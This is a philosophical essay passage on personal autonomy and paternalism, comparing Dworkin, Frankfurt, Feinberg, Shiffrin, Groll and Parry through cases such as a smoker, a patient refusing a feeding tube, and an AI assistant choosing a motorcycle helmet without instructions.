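By 1988, Dworkin no longer thought that autonomy required a person to identify with her desires. He now defined it as a "second-order capacity to reflect critically upon one's first-order preferences and desires" and the ability to identify with them or change them in light of higher-order preferences.

*Personal Autonomy* (Vice, 1999), a thesis that tests Dworkin's theory against two novels, discusses his two reasons. The first is that autonomy is a feature of how someone lives over a long period. An addict may embrace his craving today, resent it tomorrow and embrace it again next week, but it would be odd to say that he keeps gaining and losing his autonomy. The second is that brainwashing and manipulation damage a person's ability to accept or reject motives, whichever motives she identifies with.

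The old formula also made autonomy too easy to acquire. A man ashamed of his envy could become autonomous by ceasing to be ashamed of it. On the revised account, this would not make him more autonomous, because he was already able to reflect on his envy.

Vice objects that a capacity is worth little to someone who can't use it. In Henry James's *The Portrait of a Lady*, Isabel Archer is intelligent and reflective, but another person's control prevents her from living by her own values. If autonomy is only a capacity, Isabel has it, which Vice thinks is the wrong result for a theory about whole lives. In response to Dworkin's worry about time, Vice points out that people don't re-examine a desire whenever they act on it, so most identifications are fairly stable.

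Vice is probably right that Isabel's life lacks something we value and call autonomy. But the capacity seems more important for deciding whom others may overrule. Isabel's complaint is that someone thwarted her when she could have run her own life, and that complaint would be harder to make on her behalf if we first had to say that she wasn't autonomous.

### How Frankfurt's account differs

Frankfurt was mainly interested in free will and in what distinguishes persons from animals. His 1971 paper on the subject emphasises second-order *volitions*, in which a person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act. A doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug, to understand his patients, without wanting the craving to make him take it. He would have a second-order desire for the craving but no second-order volition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy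 adds that Frankfurt requires a person's identification with a desire to be "wholehearted".

On Iosa's reading, Frankfurt also requires that a person's second-order volitions shape what he does, not just match it by luck. Dworkin's contented addict counts as autonomous on Dworkin's 1976 formula, but not on Frankfurt's account, since he would go on taking the drug whatever he thought of it.

The two philosophers also disagree about whether the history of a person's desires matters. Frankfurt looks at how the desires fit together, whereas Dworkin also asks whether anyone interfered with how they came to fit. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Practical Autonomy and Bioethics*, Taylor argues that Frankfurt's theory is about free will and responsibility, not autonomy, because autonomy is a political notion. Whether or not that is fair to Frankfurt, Dworkin's question about interference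 is more useful in a dispute about paternalism.

### A smoker who wants not to want a cigarette

Sunstein gives the example of Ted, a smoker who wishes he didn't smoke. Ted wants a cigarette and also wants not to want it. On Dworkin's 1976 formula, the craving isn't authentically his, so a friend who refuses him a cigarette frustrates a desire he disowns. On the 1988 account, Ted is an autonomous person with a craving he dislikes. He can reflect on the craving and try to change it, and he keeps his standing to decide even when he gives in. What his friend must do to respect him then depends on what he has asked her to do.

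Suppose Ted gives his cigarettes to a friend on Friday and tells her not to return them before Monday, whatever he says. Dworkin's model for this case is Odysseus, who orders his men to tie him to the mast and ignore his later orders, because he knows what the Sirens' song will do to him. Dworkin thinks the men may ignore Odysseus even if he claims to have changed his mind, since that is the change he wanted to guard against. So Ted's friend respects him by refusing when he begs on Saturday. But Odysseus only had to get past the Sirens, whereas Ted may think calmly about smoking for months and decide he would rather keep smoking, so an arrangement like his should have an end date.

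Now suppose Ted has only said that he wishes he could quit, and his friend throws his cigarettes away. She acts on his higher-order preference, but she interferes without his consent and for his own good, so her act meets Dworkin's three conditions for paternalism. It is easier to defend than taking cigarettes from someone who is happy to smoke. Still, Ted hasn't asked her to intervene, and he may want to quit next year, in his own way, or without her help.

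Ted may not even care more about his higher-order preference. Perhaps he likes smoking, and only wishes he didn't because his colleagues sneer at him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that second-order reflection is often rationalisation or self-deception. His friend therefore can't assume that the higher-order preference reflects the real Ted. She can ask him, offer to help and keep any promise he asks her to make, but the conflict between his desires doesn't by itself entitle her to force him to stop.

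### The regress and manipulated reflection

If Ted's craving needs a second-order desire to make it his own, we can ask what makes the second-order desire his own. A third-order desire would need a fourth, and so on. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) distinguishes two ways of stopping this regress. Frankfurt and others appeal to the structure of a person's desires, for example whether she is wholehearted, while Dworkin and others appeal to the procedure by which she came to endorse them. *Disputing Autonomy* argues that both replies have difficulty explaining how we attribute autonomy to people.

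The 1988 account makes the regress less troubling, because Ted no longer has to endorse anything at every level. He only has to be able to question his wish to quit if he finds a reason to. Similarly, someone who adds up a bill and checks the sum once can be reasonably confident of the total without a further check.

*Exotic Journeys* also raises the objection that upbringing and biology cause second-order judgements as much as they cause cravings. It suggests the reply that second-order judgements express a more integrated self, but a man's disgust at his own desires may be the least integrated thing about him if a harsh school drilled it into him. Dworkin doesn't need that reply, because he never claimed that reflection is free of causes. He claimed that some causes improve it and others subvert it.

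He needs to explain how to tell these apart, and he admits that this has to be done "in a non ad hoc fashion". A cult might drug and isolate a recruit, who later reflects calmly and approves of all her new beliefs. Vice reports Alfred Mele's argument that such reflection may prove little, because the implanted values influence her judgment. But Vice points out that everyone starts adult life with values they didn't choose, and that some people free themselves even from values others forced on them. She suggests that an influence rules out autonomy completely only if it leaves the person permanently unable to assess or change her values.

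This works well for a strict upbringing but less well for the recruit, because outsiders can't easily tell someone who cannot question her beliefs from someone who never wants to. We can at least find out whether the cult hides information or punishes people for asking questions. A procedural test has the advantage of focusing on what the manipulators do.

Iosa argues that Dworkin's two original conditions don't fit together. If second-order preferences are just attitudes that people happen to have, there is no reason to protect the process that produces them. If they result from reflection, that reflection needs some other standard for judging desires, and a person can then be autonomous without identifying with her desires. In his 1988 revision, Dworkin comes close to accepting that autonomy doesn't need this identification, because he requires only the capacity to reflect.

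Iosa thinks the standard must also be objective, but this doesn't follow. Joel Feinberg, whom Vice quotes, describes rational reflection as testing tentative principles against principles the person already accepts. Ted can judge his craving by his wish to see his children grow up, and he could question that wish too if he had reason to.

### Contented people in oppressive roles

Vice describes a wife who sincerely wants to devote her life to her husband's comfort because she has never known she could live differently. She identifies with this desire, but Vice says she fails the test of procedural independence. The case is harder if she later learns about the alternatives, perhaps tries one for a few years, and returns to her old life by choice. Her preference may still be adaptive, but on Dworkin's account she is autonomous as long as she can reflect critically on it.

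Vice's main example is Stevens, the butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's *The Remains of the Day*. He has given his life to serving Lord Darlington, identifies completely with his role, and thinks a lot about what makes a butler great. Near the end of the novel he realises that he can't even say he made his own mistakes. Vice argues that Stevens meets both of Dworkin's conditions without governing his own life. She concludes that autonomy requires a more radical kind of reflection, and that some values prevent it because of their content.

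Dworkin could reply that Stevens asks how to serve well but hardly ever whether to serve. If Stevens was unable to ask whether to serve, he lacked the capacity for autonomy, and Dworkin doesn't need to add a rule about which values are acceptable. If he was able to ask but didn't, he was an autonomous man who used his autonomy poorly. The second description is harsh, but it doesn't seem obviously false.

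Others think autonomy must have some particular content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes accounts that also require "substantive independence", meaning that other people do not constrain how one forms one's desires and plans. Reath (1998), in *Autonomy, ethical*, describes another approach, which requires an autonomous person to be able to revise her values in light of objective or fully reasonable ones. Knutzen (2020), in *The Trouble with Formal Views of Autonomy*, calls theories of this second kind "normative-capacity accounts", because they require an ability to recognise and respond to the norms that apply to one's choices. *Autonomy and Orthonomy* similarly argues that governing oneself always depends on being able to govern oneself well.

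Dworkin considered requiring substantive independence but rejected it because he could find no version that excluded the servile lackey without also excluding loyal or compassionate people, whose actions also depend partly on the needs of others. In 1988 he added that there are many ways to give a life meaning, and that people with different values have to be able to share a basic moral concept. An autonomous person could therefore be "a tyrant or a slave". He expected people who regularly examine their own values to be suspicious of authority and custom, but he didn't make this part of his definition.

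A note in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out a paradox in using a substantive account of autonomy to deny that people who live under oppressive values are autonomous. Such an account implies that a subservient wife has a lower moral status than the husband who dominates her, because he has the independence she lacks. This is a serious problem if autonomy is what protects people from interference, because she would lose that protection when she most needs it.

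Freyenhagen argues in *Autonomy's Substance* that autonomy must be substantive if it is to qualify people for the full set of liberal rights. On this view, we should judge an account of autonomy by whether reasonable people could accept its values, not by whether it is neutral. We can fairly ask the same of Dworkin's account, which assumes that critical reflection is worth protecting.

Distinguishing between basic and ideal autonomy, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy does, resolves part of the dispute. Basic autonomy is a minimal status that most adults have and that is a barrier to paternalism. Ideal autonomy is a goal that few people, if any, reach. Stevens and the wife may be far from the ideal and still have basic autonomy. We can wish they had lived more independently without concluding that anyone may overrule them.

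### Paternalism as insurance

Dworkin published his account of justified paternalism in a 1972 essay, before his theory of autonomy. He thinks consent is the only acceptable basis for deciding when paternalism is justified. He argues that because we all know we are sometimes ignorant, irrational or weak-willed, it would be prudent to take out "social insurance policies" that let the state restrict us in certain limited ways. The test for a proposed restriction is whether fully rational people would accept it as protection.

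Dworkin thinks rational people would accept some restrictions on decisions that are dangerous, far-reaching and irreversible, especially those that destroy a person's ability to make later choices. They would also accept some restrictions on decisions made under extreme pressure, such as many decisions to commit suicide. He thinks they would reject an absolute ban on suicide but accept an enforced waiting period. He imagines a board, with one member picked by the applicant, that would have to talk with the applicant but couldn't forbid the suicide. Arneson's pouting young adult would therefore have to wait, but nobody could stop him permanently, and Arneson would think that was too little protection.

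The last group involves dangers that people don't properly understand or appreciate. Dworkin describes three smokers:

- The first doesn't know the facts, for example that smoking one to two packs a day shortens life expectancy by 6.2 years (Dworkin's figure). He needs information.
- The second knows the facts and wants to stop, but lacks the willpower. Coercion would help him achieve his own goal.
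- The third knows the facts but gives them too little weight because the danger is remote. To justify coercing him, the state has to argue that an accurate assessment would lead him to stop.

Dworkin acknowledges that none of these descriptions fits contented smokers, whom a ban would also stop. A ban on making cigarettes would also restrict manufacturers in order to protect their customers. Dworkin calls this "impure" paternalism and thinks it may need stronger reasons, because the manufacturers lose some liberty without even the consolation that it is for their own good.

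Dworkin sets two limits on all such laws. First, the authorities, not the citizen, must prove what the harm is and how likely it is. Second, if society can achieve the same end without restricting liberty, it must do so, even at great expense. He also considers what an activity means to people. A seat belt hardly affects driving, but a ban on mountaineering could take away something central to a climber's sense of who he is. The helmet law falls between these. The motorcyclist can still ride, but without the wind that she enjoys, and for the Sikh riders the law interferes with much more than riding.

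In "Paternalism: Some Second Thoughts" (1988), Dworkin accepts that his original definition, which covered only interference with liberty, was too narrow for some purposes. He counts a doctor who lies to her terminally ill patients as a paternalist, and also a professor who refuses to recommend a student to a university where he would be "out of his league", although neither uses force.

Dworkin's theory of autonomy explains what is wrong with the doctor's lie, because her patients can't reflect properly on how to spend their last months if they don't know that they are dying. It explains less about the professor, because he may have told the student exactly what he thinks, and the student can reflect as well as before. If the professor wrongs the student, it is probably by taking over the student's decision.

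### Agreement that nobody gave

The motorcyclist never agreed to a helmet law, whereas real insurance binds people because they bought it, and Odysseus himself gave his men the order. Dworkin accepts that citizens consent at most to a system of government whose representatives may protect their interests in limited ways, and he compares this consent to a blank cheque. He also warns that a dispute about what rational people would accept may really be a dispute about values.

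The test can mean two things. We might ask whether this particular woman would agree to the law if she reasoned well from her own values. She wouldn't, because she knows the risk and prefers to feel the wind. A Christian Scientist would likewise refuse a policy that required blood transfusions, since, as Dworkin says, rejecting "impure substances" may matter more to him than staying alive. Or we might ask whether rational people in general would agree. The helmet law might then pass, but because of what other, imaginary people care about, and calling that her consent would be misleading. This second version is close to the "real will" theories that Dworkin rejects.

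Hypothetical agreement is more useful as a test of whether a law is reasonable. A legislator who asks whether the rider could accept a restriction has to consider her aims as well as his own. *The nature of autonomy* (1988), the first chapter of Dworkin's book, quotes a similar idea from T. M. Scanlon, who limits the state to powers that citizens could recognise while regarding themselves as equal, autonomous and rational. But Scanlon uses the idea to defend free speech against the state. Dworkin uses it to justify giving the state more power, so if he misjudges what people would accept, they lose a liberty they never agreed to give up.

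It is therefore better to get actual consent wherever possible. Smokers like Ted could sign a register asking shops not to sell them cigarettes. Dworkin's least restrictive alternative rule seems to require trying something like this before a ban, even though it would be expensive to run and would miss people who never got round to signing.

*Against Paternalism* argues that Dworkin's position reduces to Tom Beauchamp's view that paternalism is never justified. One could reach that conclusion by saying that a restriction someone would agree to isn't imposed on her, so no restriction Dworkin approves of is paternalism. This works only if hypothetical agreement counts as actual agreement. Dworkin shouldn't accept that, since he insists that we should not disguise the ways we interfere with people.

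### Choosing to obey

Neither version of Dworkin's theory supports deferring to every preference. The 1976 formula favours deferring to desires that a person accepts, provided nobody manipulated her into accepting them. The 1988 account favours leaving decisions to people who can reflect on their desires, and others can learn from their higher-order preferences what kind of help they might welcome. Neither version requires a person to be fully informed or to reason without error, so both protect many choices that an idealised version of the person would reject.

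On Dworkin's account, people who choose to obey others can also be autonomous. One of his examples is a man who genuinely wants to do whatever his mother or his government tells him. If nobody manipulated him into wanting this, he is autonomous, although he has given up his substantive independence. The same applies to a nun who takes a vow of obedience, or a patient who listens to her doctor and then asks him to decide. If the doctor insisted, for the sake of her autonomy, that she work through the options herself, he would be overriding a decision she had already made.

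This seems right about the patient but is harder to accept about the contented slave. Dworkin can call the slave autonomous and still refuse to enforce a slavery contract, because he objects to making the decision irrevocable, whereas the patient can change her mind and the nun can usually leave her convent.

On Dworkin's 1988 account, the woman who has followed an engine's advice for ten years is autonomous if she can still question the arrangement and decide to end it, however often she has followed the advice. But if the advice has always seemed good to her, neither she nor anyone else has had occasion to find out whether she still can.

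## Respect for a person's authority over their own good

Suppose the woman who has followed an engine's advice for ten years now wants to ignore it, even though the advice is better than her own judgement. Several philosophers think she should still be the one to decide, for reasons that don't depend on any theory of welfare. They hold that a paternalist can wrong someone even when right about what is good for her, because the decision belongs to her.

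### Personal sovereignty

Feinberg (1983), in *Autonomy, Sovereignty, and Privacy*, compares a person to a country. Peru may govern its own territory even if a foreign government would do it better. A person also has a domain, which covers her body, her privacy, her property and at least the major decisions of her life, such as what to study and whom to marry. Feinberg follows Mill in also including whatever else mainly and directly affects the person who decides. A bachelor who drinks himself into a stupor every evening but turns up fresh for work is acting within his domain, even if he could have spent the time improving himself and his colleagues feel sad about him. Feinberg says it would be just as preposterous for one country to invade another for neglecting its own culture.

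A person's consent is both necessary and sufficient within her own domain. The state violates her sovereignty if it sterilises her against her will. It also violates her sovereignty if it forbids the operation as imprudent when she asks for it and a doctor is willing.

The comparison between a person's sovereignty and a country's seems to fail when a government murders some of its own citizens, because other countries may then intervene. Feinberg answers that a country is made up of people, who have rights, whereas a person is made up of organs, desires and values, which have none. So a person's claim to sovereignty is stronger than a country's.

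He lists four ways in which someone's right to decide could be related to her good:

1. The right is only a means to her good, so it lapses when it stops serving it.
2. The right and the good never conflict, because interference always costs her more than her own foolishness would.
3. The right doesn't derive from her good, and it wins when they conflict.
4. Neither has priority, so we have to weigh them in each case.

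Feinberg thinks Mill mostly held the first view and was tempted by the second, which nobody could prove. He prefers the third because he thinks it is the only one compatible with sovereignty. In its defence, he asks readers to imagine that others are overruling them. They would welcome the correction of a factual mistake, but they would resent being overruled about values or about which risks are worth taking. They might even have knowingly made a choice that was bad for them, for the sake of someone else or a cause.

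This shows that people don't want others to overrule them, but it doesn't by itself show that they have a right against it, since people also resent parking fines they deserve. Feinberg admits that he can't prove the doctrine and hopes that it fits how readers already think about their own lives.

Sovereignty is also different from having many options. Feinberg imagines people dragging a man, kicking and struggling, out of a police state and into a liberal democracy. He has far more freedom afterwards, but they have violated his sovereignty.

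### Putting one's own judgement in place of another's

The philosopher Seana Shiffrin thinks the usual definitions of paternalism are too narrow because they require the paternalist to act for the other person's good. *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will* (Groll, 2012) quotes a passage from 2000 in which she says the motive can simply be that the paternalist "knows better than the agent" about something the agent has authority to do. Suppose the motorcyclist gives money every month to a donkey sanctuary, and her brother secretly redirects it to a hospital because he considers himself a better judge of charities. Although he isn't trying to make her life go better, he has replaced her judgement with his own on a matter that was hers to decide, and Shiffrin thinks this is what is wrong with paternalism.

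On her account, some acts that look paternalistic are not. A court might refuse to enforce a grossly unfair contract to protect the person who signed it from their own bad judgement. It might instead refuse because it is unwilling to help the other party exploit them, and in that case it doesn't claim to know better than they do. Groll agrees that we shouldn't confuse refusing to take part in something on grounds of conscience with paternalism.

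The same objection applies when the paternalist appeals to the person's own values. In *Internal and External Paternalism*, Ben-Moshe describes Mr R., who tells his wife that he would never prefer death to life, whatever his physical condition. Two years later, a fall from a horse leaves him paralysed and unable to breathe without a ventilator. After a few days, with full capacity to decide, he asks his doctors to disconnect it. An intern thinks the doctors should refuse because Mr R. isn't thinking in terms of the values he has long lived by. Ben-Moshe calls this internal paternalism and considers it easier to justify than imposing society's values on Mr R. But he points out that the intern is still replacing the judgement Mr R. is making now with the one he would make under better conditions.

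So a paternalist can't answer Shiffrin's objection by saying "I'm only giving you what you really want". This seems right in Mr R's case. When he made the earlier remark, he was guessing what paralysis would be like. The intern can remind him of it and ask him to wait, since he has had only a few days to find out what paralysis is like, but the remark doesn't entitle her to decide for him.

### When a refusal settles the matter

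Groll's main example is Bob, who has had a stroke and needs a feeding tube to survive. Bob understands the operation and its small risks, and refuses it because he doesn't think it is worth the risk. Everyone agrees that the doctor should not operate. But if she told Bob that *she* had decided against surgery because he didn't want it, he would have reason to be annoyed, since it wasn't her decision to make.

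According to Groll, the doctor has treated Bob's will as "substantially decisive" when she should have treated it as "structurally decisive". Suppose, with invented numbers, that the tube would add 10 units to Bob's welfare and going against his wishes would subtract 12. A doctor who treats his will as substantially decisive adds these up and doesn't operate, but she would have operated if the second number had been 9. If she treats his will as structurally decisive, his refusal works like an order, and whether the tube is good for him is irrelevant to what she may do.

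Groll contrasts this kind of authority with an expert's. It makes no sense to say "I know your claim is false, but your making it gives me a reason to believe it", but it does make sense to say "I know that what you demand will do no good, but your demanding it gives me a reason to do it". This is why the motorcyclist's brother, the trauma surgeon, gains no power over her by knowing more about head injuries.

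Groll also uses the distinction to explain how people can act paternalistically without going against anyone's will. In his example, Sabina secretly pays off her friend Ernest's debts. If it has never occurred to Ernest that anyone might do this, he has no will on the matter for her to oppose. Or he may be longing for her to do it, but she hasn't considered what he wants. Groll therefore defines paternalism as acting for someone's good without treating that person's will as structurally decisive.

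Bob's authority lets him refuse the operation but not always insist on it, because his doctor may have reasons for declining that have nothing to do with him. On the account of authority that Groll considers, Bob can demand only that she not decline *merely* because she thinks the operation would be bad for him.

Groll doubts that authority explains every case. He imagines Eleanor, who bans trans fats from her company's cafeteria for her employees' sake, although they all object. Zella introduces the same ban because her employees ask for it and persuade her that it would be good for them, but she doesn't think she needs their permission. Neither employer treats the employees' will as structurally decisive, yet only Eleanor seems to do wrong. Groll suggests that her attitude makes the difference, because she thinks her employees can judge soundly but are failing to. This is close to Shiffrin's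 view, and Cholbi (2016) groups the two as objecting to people who substitute their own judgement about someone else's ends or means.

But Eleanor may be correct about her employees. Groll leaves open why acting on a justified belief of this kind would be wrong, calling it "a hard question". He later defended the view that paternalism between competent adults always violates a right. Sheintul (2022) argues in *On the Normative Connection between Paternalism and Rights* that Groll misidentifies which right it violates.

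### Control over how others use one's good

Jonathan Parry, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, answers Groll's question by arguing that people have a right to control how others use their good, just as they have a right to control how others use their bodies and property. Van Oosterum, in *Paternalism and Exclusion*, explains that using someone's good means justifying an act by saying that it benefits her. Parry (2024), in *Why Paternalism is Wrong (When it is Wrong)*, holds that once a competent person rejects a benefit, others may not appeal to it to justify what they do. On this view, a doctor who operates on Bob for his own good after Bob has refused is like a neighbour who takes Bob's car after Bob has said no, which is wrong even if the neighbour drives well.

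In the 2024 version, the trespass is benefiting people against their will. LSE's *Why Paternalism Is Wrong (When It Is Wrong)* (2026) summarises the published paper slightly differently, as an objection to benefiting people "without adequately consulting our will". The later wording presumably covers Sabina too.

Parry's view need not have the strange implication that you must lend money to a friend who will spend it on drugs. If the friend says that what he does with the money is his own business, then on Parry's account he can stop you from citing his good as your justification for refusing. But you don't need to justify keeping your own money, whereas a surgeon does need to justify cutting someone open.

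Van Oosterum objects that a reason can be *about* a person without belonging to her, and finds it mysterious how anyone could own the reasons that her welfare gives to other people. This may be less mysterious than it seems, because people often control one another's reasons. For example, a woman who is owed £50 can cancel the debt, and the debtor then has no reason to pay. However, her power over the debt comes from an agreement, while the feeding tube would be good for Bob because of facts about his body. Parry still has to explain why Bob has a similar power over the reasons those facts give other people.

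### Holding an objective theory and still deferring

Everyone in this dispute can accept that Bob would be better off with the tube. The last premise of the argument from objective welfare to paternalism is that a strong enough reason to benefit someone makes interference permissible. Feinberg and Groll reject only this premise. They and anyone who accepts Shiffrin's account of why paternalism is wrong reject it for competent adults, at least in ordinary cases. Parry rejects slightly more, because he thinks the benefit can't justify anything once the person has refused it. An objectivist about welfare can accept any of these views and still think that Rawls's grass counter is wasting his life.

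The problem is harder for governments because they often can't simply leave people alone. A city, for example, may have to choose between building a library and a swimming pool. Daniel Haybron and Valerie Tiberius propose "pragmatic subjectivism" for such policies. They argue that respect for citizens forbids a government to assume any theory of welfare, objective or subjective. It should promote what the people concerned see as good for them, based on their values rather than every passing preference. This might be pleasure for one person and excellence for another. An official who believes in Hooker's five goods could follow this policy while thinking that many citizens are mistaken about what is good for them.

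Economists can combine the two in a similar way. Thoma (2021), in *On the Possibility of an Anti-Paternalist Behavioural Welfare Economics*, distinguishes "welfare" as economists measure it from what is truly good for a person. If welfare in this sense is the same as a person's true good, economists should defer to people's preferences only if these determine what is good for them or are the best evidence of it. If it is different, economists might defer out of respect for people's autonomy, or to stay neutral between ideas of the good life, while accepting that people can be wrong about their own good. Thoma doesn't commit to any of these justifications. She asks whether economists can defer to people whose choices are inconsistent.

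One way to defer to people who choose inconsistently would be to work out their latent preferences, but Thoma agrees with Sugden that such people don't generally have a consistent set hidden in their minds. The preferences a person would have in ideal conditions may have little to do with her. For example, someone who already knew everything in every library might have no wish to read, but we can't infer from this whether the rest of us would like a library.

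Thoma defends a two-step method from the economists B. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel. The economist first discards choices that are clearly mistakes, such as when a vegetarian with a sweet tooth avoids mince pies because she wrongly thinks they contain meat. The economist then looks for consistent patterns in the remaining choices. If she never takes liquorice when there is chocolate, wherever the cafeteria puts them, chocolate is better for her by this measure. If she takes whichever of chocolate and a banana comes first in the line, the method doesn't rank them. It also wouldn't rank the insurance plans for Sunstein's Mary, who likes whichever one her employer enrols her in. That seems more honest than inventing a preference for her, though her employer still has to pick a default.

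Groll's distinction suggests a worry about both proposals. A city that adds up its citizens' values and acts on the total treats those values as substantially decisive, like the doctor who decides on Bob's behalf. But no citizen has authority over what the whole city builds, so none can complain that the city has taken over her decision. Bob could fairly complain, though, if the city used the same total to decide whether he gets a feeding tube.

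### Preferences and decisions

Economists mostly measure preferences, whereas Bob's doctor has to obey his decision. People usually decide in line with their preferences, but not always. For example, a woman who needs a new hip may be offered an operation next month and much prefer that to another year of pain. But she has promised to look after her sister's children that month, which she couldn't do on crutches, so she tells the surgeon that she would love to have the operation but has decided against it.

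A surgeon who deferred to her preference rather than her decision would operate, perhaps telling himself that she refused only out of duty. He should clearly respect her decision and send her home, and nearly everyone would agree even if they thought the sister could easily find a babysitter. Feinberg writes in a note that people like her, who have made a commitment, may be "morally bound" not to choose what they would otherwise prefer, and he thinks it implausible to treat such integrity as a psychological impairment.

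An economist might reply that there is no conflict, because she prefers, all things considered, to keep her promise. This is true if "preference" means whatever ranking lies behind a person's choice, but then we can't infer from her preference what she would like or what would be good for her. The surgeon would owe her the same deference even if there were no such ranking, for example if she was torn between the two options and finally just picked one.

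Ernest's case is the reverse, because he has a preference but has made no decision. He wants Sabina to pay his debts but hasn't asked her to. His preference gives her a good reason to offer help, but it doesn't authorise her to go through his bank statements.

Preferences and decisions call for different kinds of deference. A person's preference is evidence of what would please or benefit her. It can count for a great deal, but other people still have to weigh it with other facts about her good. Her decision about her own affairs determines what they may do. Suppose a woman declines an operation because her sister is relying on her, and the surgeon later hears that the sister has made other arrangements. He should telephone the woman rather than assume she now wants the operation and book it, because the news may change her mind but only she can change the decision.

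### Why authority doesn't come in degrees

Feinberg accepts that people are able to govern themselves to different degrees, yet he makes sovereignty absolute for everyone who has it. Bromwich and Millum (2026), in *The Separate Grounds of Competence*, describe a similar division: competent people can exercise their autonomy rights, for instance by consenting to something, and people who aren't competent lack those rights. Suppose two patients refuse a feeding tube, one just above the line for competence and the other just below it. They may differ no more than one person does between a good afternoon and a bad one, but the doctor has to respect the first patient's refusal and may operate on the second. If people have authority because they can govern themselves, it is odd that such a small difference in ability matters so much.

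One reply is that authority over one's own life is a status like the right to vote, which isn't reduced for people who understand less about the issues. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a reason for setting the minimum low enough to include most adults, which is that autonomy is tied to other things that apply to nearly everyone, such as legal responsibility and equal political standing. A low minimum also spares people from having to prove how well they reason whenever someone wants to overrule them. These are good reasons to have a minimum, but they don't help the two patients close to it.

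Groll's account helps them more. He discusses Carl, who also refuses a feeding tube but is confused about where he is and has conspiratorial beliefs about his doctor. Carl doesn't have the authority to decide his treatment. But forcing surgery on him could be traumatic, and Groll thinks having some control over his life may be part of what is good for him. His refusal can therefore still make it better not to operate. A patient who falls just short of competence loses the right to make the decision, but his wishes still count. Groll also notes that people can be competent to make one decision and not another, so a patient who can't weigh up surgery may still be entitled to choose where he lives.

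Another option is to vary how voluntary a choice must be to deserve protection. Feinberg protects only choices that are voluntary enough, and Arneson explains that Feinberg sets a higher standard when the possible harm is more severe or harder to reverse. This explains many ordinary precautions. However, it means that Bob could be competent to accept the tube, which carries little risk, but not to refuse it, because refusing will kill him. His doctor's view of what is bad for him then helps determine whether he has any authority.

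Feinberg could answer that a more dangerous choice requires stronger evidence that it is really Bob's, not better reasons for it. Similarly, a bank checks the signature on a large cheque more carefully without asking whether the customer is spending her money wisely. Feinberg's answer would be fair as long as doctors don't start judging whether the choice is wise. In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 is meant to prevent this by testing how a person reaches a decision rather than whether the decision is good.

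### Trivial choices and disastrous ones

Feinberg admits that sovereignty is "an all or nothing concept". A single foreign fishing boat in a country's waters infringes its sovereignty just as a squadron of jet fighters over the capital does, though the fighters are more serious. So he can't defend seat belt laws by saying that they take away only a little autonomy. He also has to protect disastrous choices. He argues that if Canada voted to become the fifty-first American state and foreign threats prevented it, Canada could rightly complain that the threats had violated its sovereignty. By the same reasoning, an adult may give up his own freedom for good, even by selling himself into slavery, provided that his choice is truly voluntary.

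To deal with trivial choices, Feinberg suggests limiting sovereignty to the critical decisions in a person's life. This gives an attractive result about helmets. Feinberg counts the choice of a church as critical, while feeling the wind probably isn't critical for most riders, so the Sikh riders would have a claim that the others lack. But somebody has to decide which choices are critical, and a woman who has built her life around riding might include feeling the wind. Limiting sovereignty this way also doesn't help with disastrous choices, because those are usually critical.

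Feinberg's own position is less strict than the fishing boat example suggests. Arneson points out that it concerns criminal law, and that Feinberg would let a government tax cigarettes partly to discourage people, for their own good, from smoking. Feinberg replies that criminal penalties coerce and condemn people in a way that taxes don't. That is true, but such a tax looks very similar to the fishing boat example. If the harm to smokers is a good reason for the tax, it is hard to see why it is no reason at all for a ban.

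Disastrous choices are the bigger problem. In Arneson's example, Tom, a pouting young adult, wants to kill himself over a disappointment, and most people think someone should stop him. Van Oosterum considers a reply based on the philosopher David Owens's distinction between wronging someone and acting wrongly. If I break a promise to meet a friend because I stopped to help someone hit by a car, I wrong my friend but do the right thing. Perhaps whoever stops Tom also wrongs him but does the right thing.

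Van Oosterum argues that Parry can't use this reply. The only thing that could make it right to stop Tom *for his own sake* is his good, and Tom has ruled that out as a justification. If the justification is his parents' grief, stopping him is no longer paternalism. Parry has suggested a milder reading, on which using someone's good against his will is a trespass but the good can still justify an act. Van Oosterum doubts that this would differ much from other views. The milder reading seems more promising than that, because a trespass can be justified and still be a trespass. A neighbour can be justified in breaking down a man's door to put out a fire, even if the man has told him to keep off the property, but he may still owe the man an apology and a new door.

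Groll's view faces a similar difficulty. If Tom's will excludes all considerations of his good, nobody may act on them, however much is at stake. If it excludes them only when they are weak, his will is just one more thing to weigh. Groll could say that it excludes them up to a limit. Promises seem to work this way. A promise to meet for lunch rules out staying home because of rain, but not because the house is on fire. Van Oosterum considers limits based on particular goods, amounts of pain, or whether the person's desires are informed, and finds each arbitrary or unable to handle Tom's case. Van Oosterum concludes that we should simply weigh autonomy against welfare, which is the fourth relation on Feinberg's list.

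A vague limit need not defeat Groll's view. Promises have vague limits too, since nobody can say exactly how serious an emergency must be to excuse missing a promised lunch. A greater problem is that somebody has to measure how much is at stake for Tom by a standard that Tom rejects. The same would then be true of Bob, who will also die without treatment. A doctor who accepted such a limit would have to determine whether Bob's case was beyond it before she could obey him, and he could again tell her that this wasn't her decision to make.

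## Deciding for someone who has not said what they want

Bob has told his doctor that he doesn't want a feeding tube, but people who act for others often know less about what they want. Suppose the motorcyclist is going on holiday somewhere that doesn't require helmets, and asks an AI assistant to hire her a motorcycle for a week. The hire company's form asks whether to include a helmet, and she hasn't mentioned one. The assistant can't settle this by deferring to her, because she hasn't decided anything about the helmet. Leaving the box blank wouldn't avoid the choice either, since the company would then do whatever it normally does.

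Anyone who acts for another person must sometimes choose without an instruction, because no instructions cover everything, and someone who specified every detail in advance would have done most of the work herself. When an instruction is missing, what respect for the person requires depends on why it is missing.

Sometimes the person has delegated the choice, like the patient who asks her doctor to decide, and he defers to her by choosing.

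Sometimes she has set a task and said nothing about a detail, as with the helmet. She can still answer a question, so the assistant has to weigh the trouble of asking her against the consequences of guessing wrong. If the helmet is free, the assistant can include one, because she can leave it in her hotel room. If it adds £60 to the bill, the assistant should probably ask. An assistant that doesn't ask has to use a default. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) measured how clinical language models respond to statements of what patients want, using English prompts and American clinical norms. The models differed both in their default values and in how much a stated preference changed their advice. Two similar patients who say nothing about their priorities could therefore get different recommendations because their hospitals use different models.

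The hardest cases involve people who can't currently decide for themselves because they are unconscious, have severe dementia or are very young. Some of them can't say what they want, and even when they can, their answer doesn't settle the matter.

### Substituted judgement and best interests

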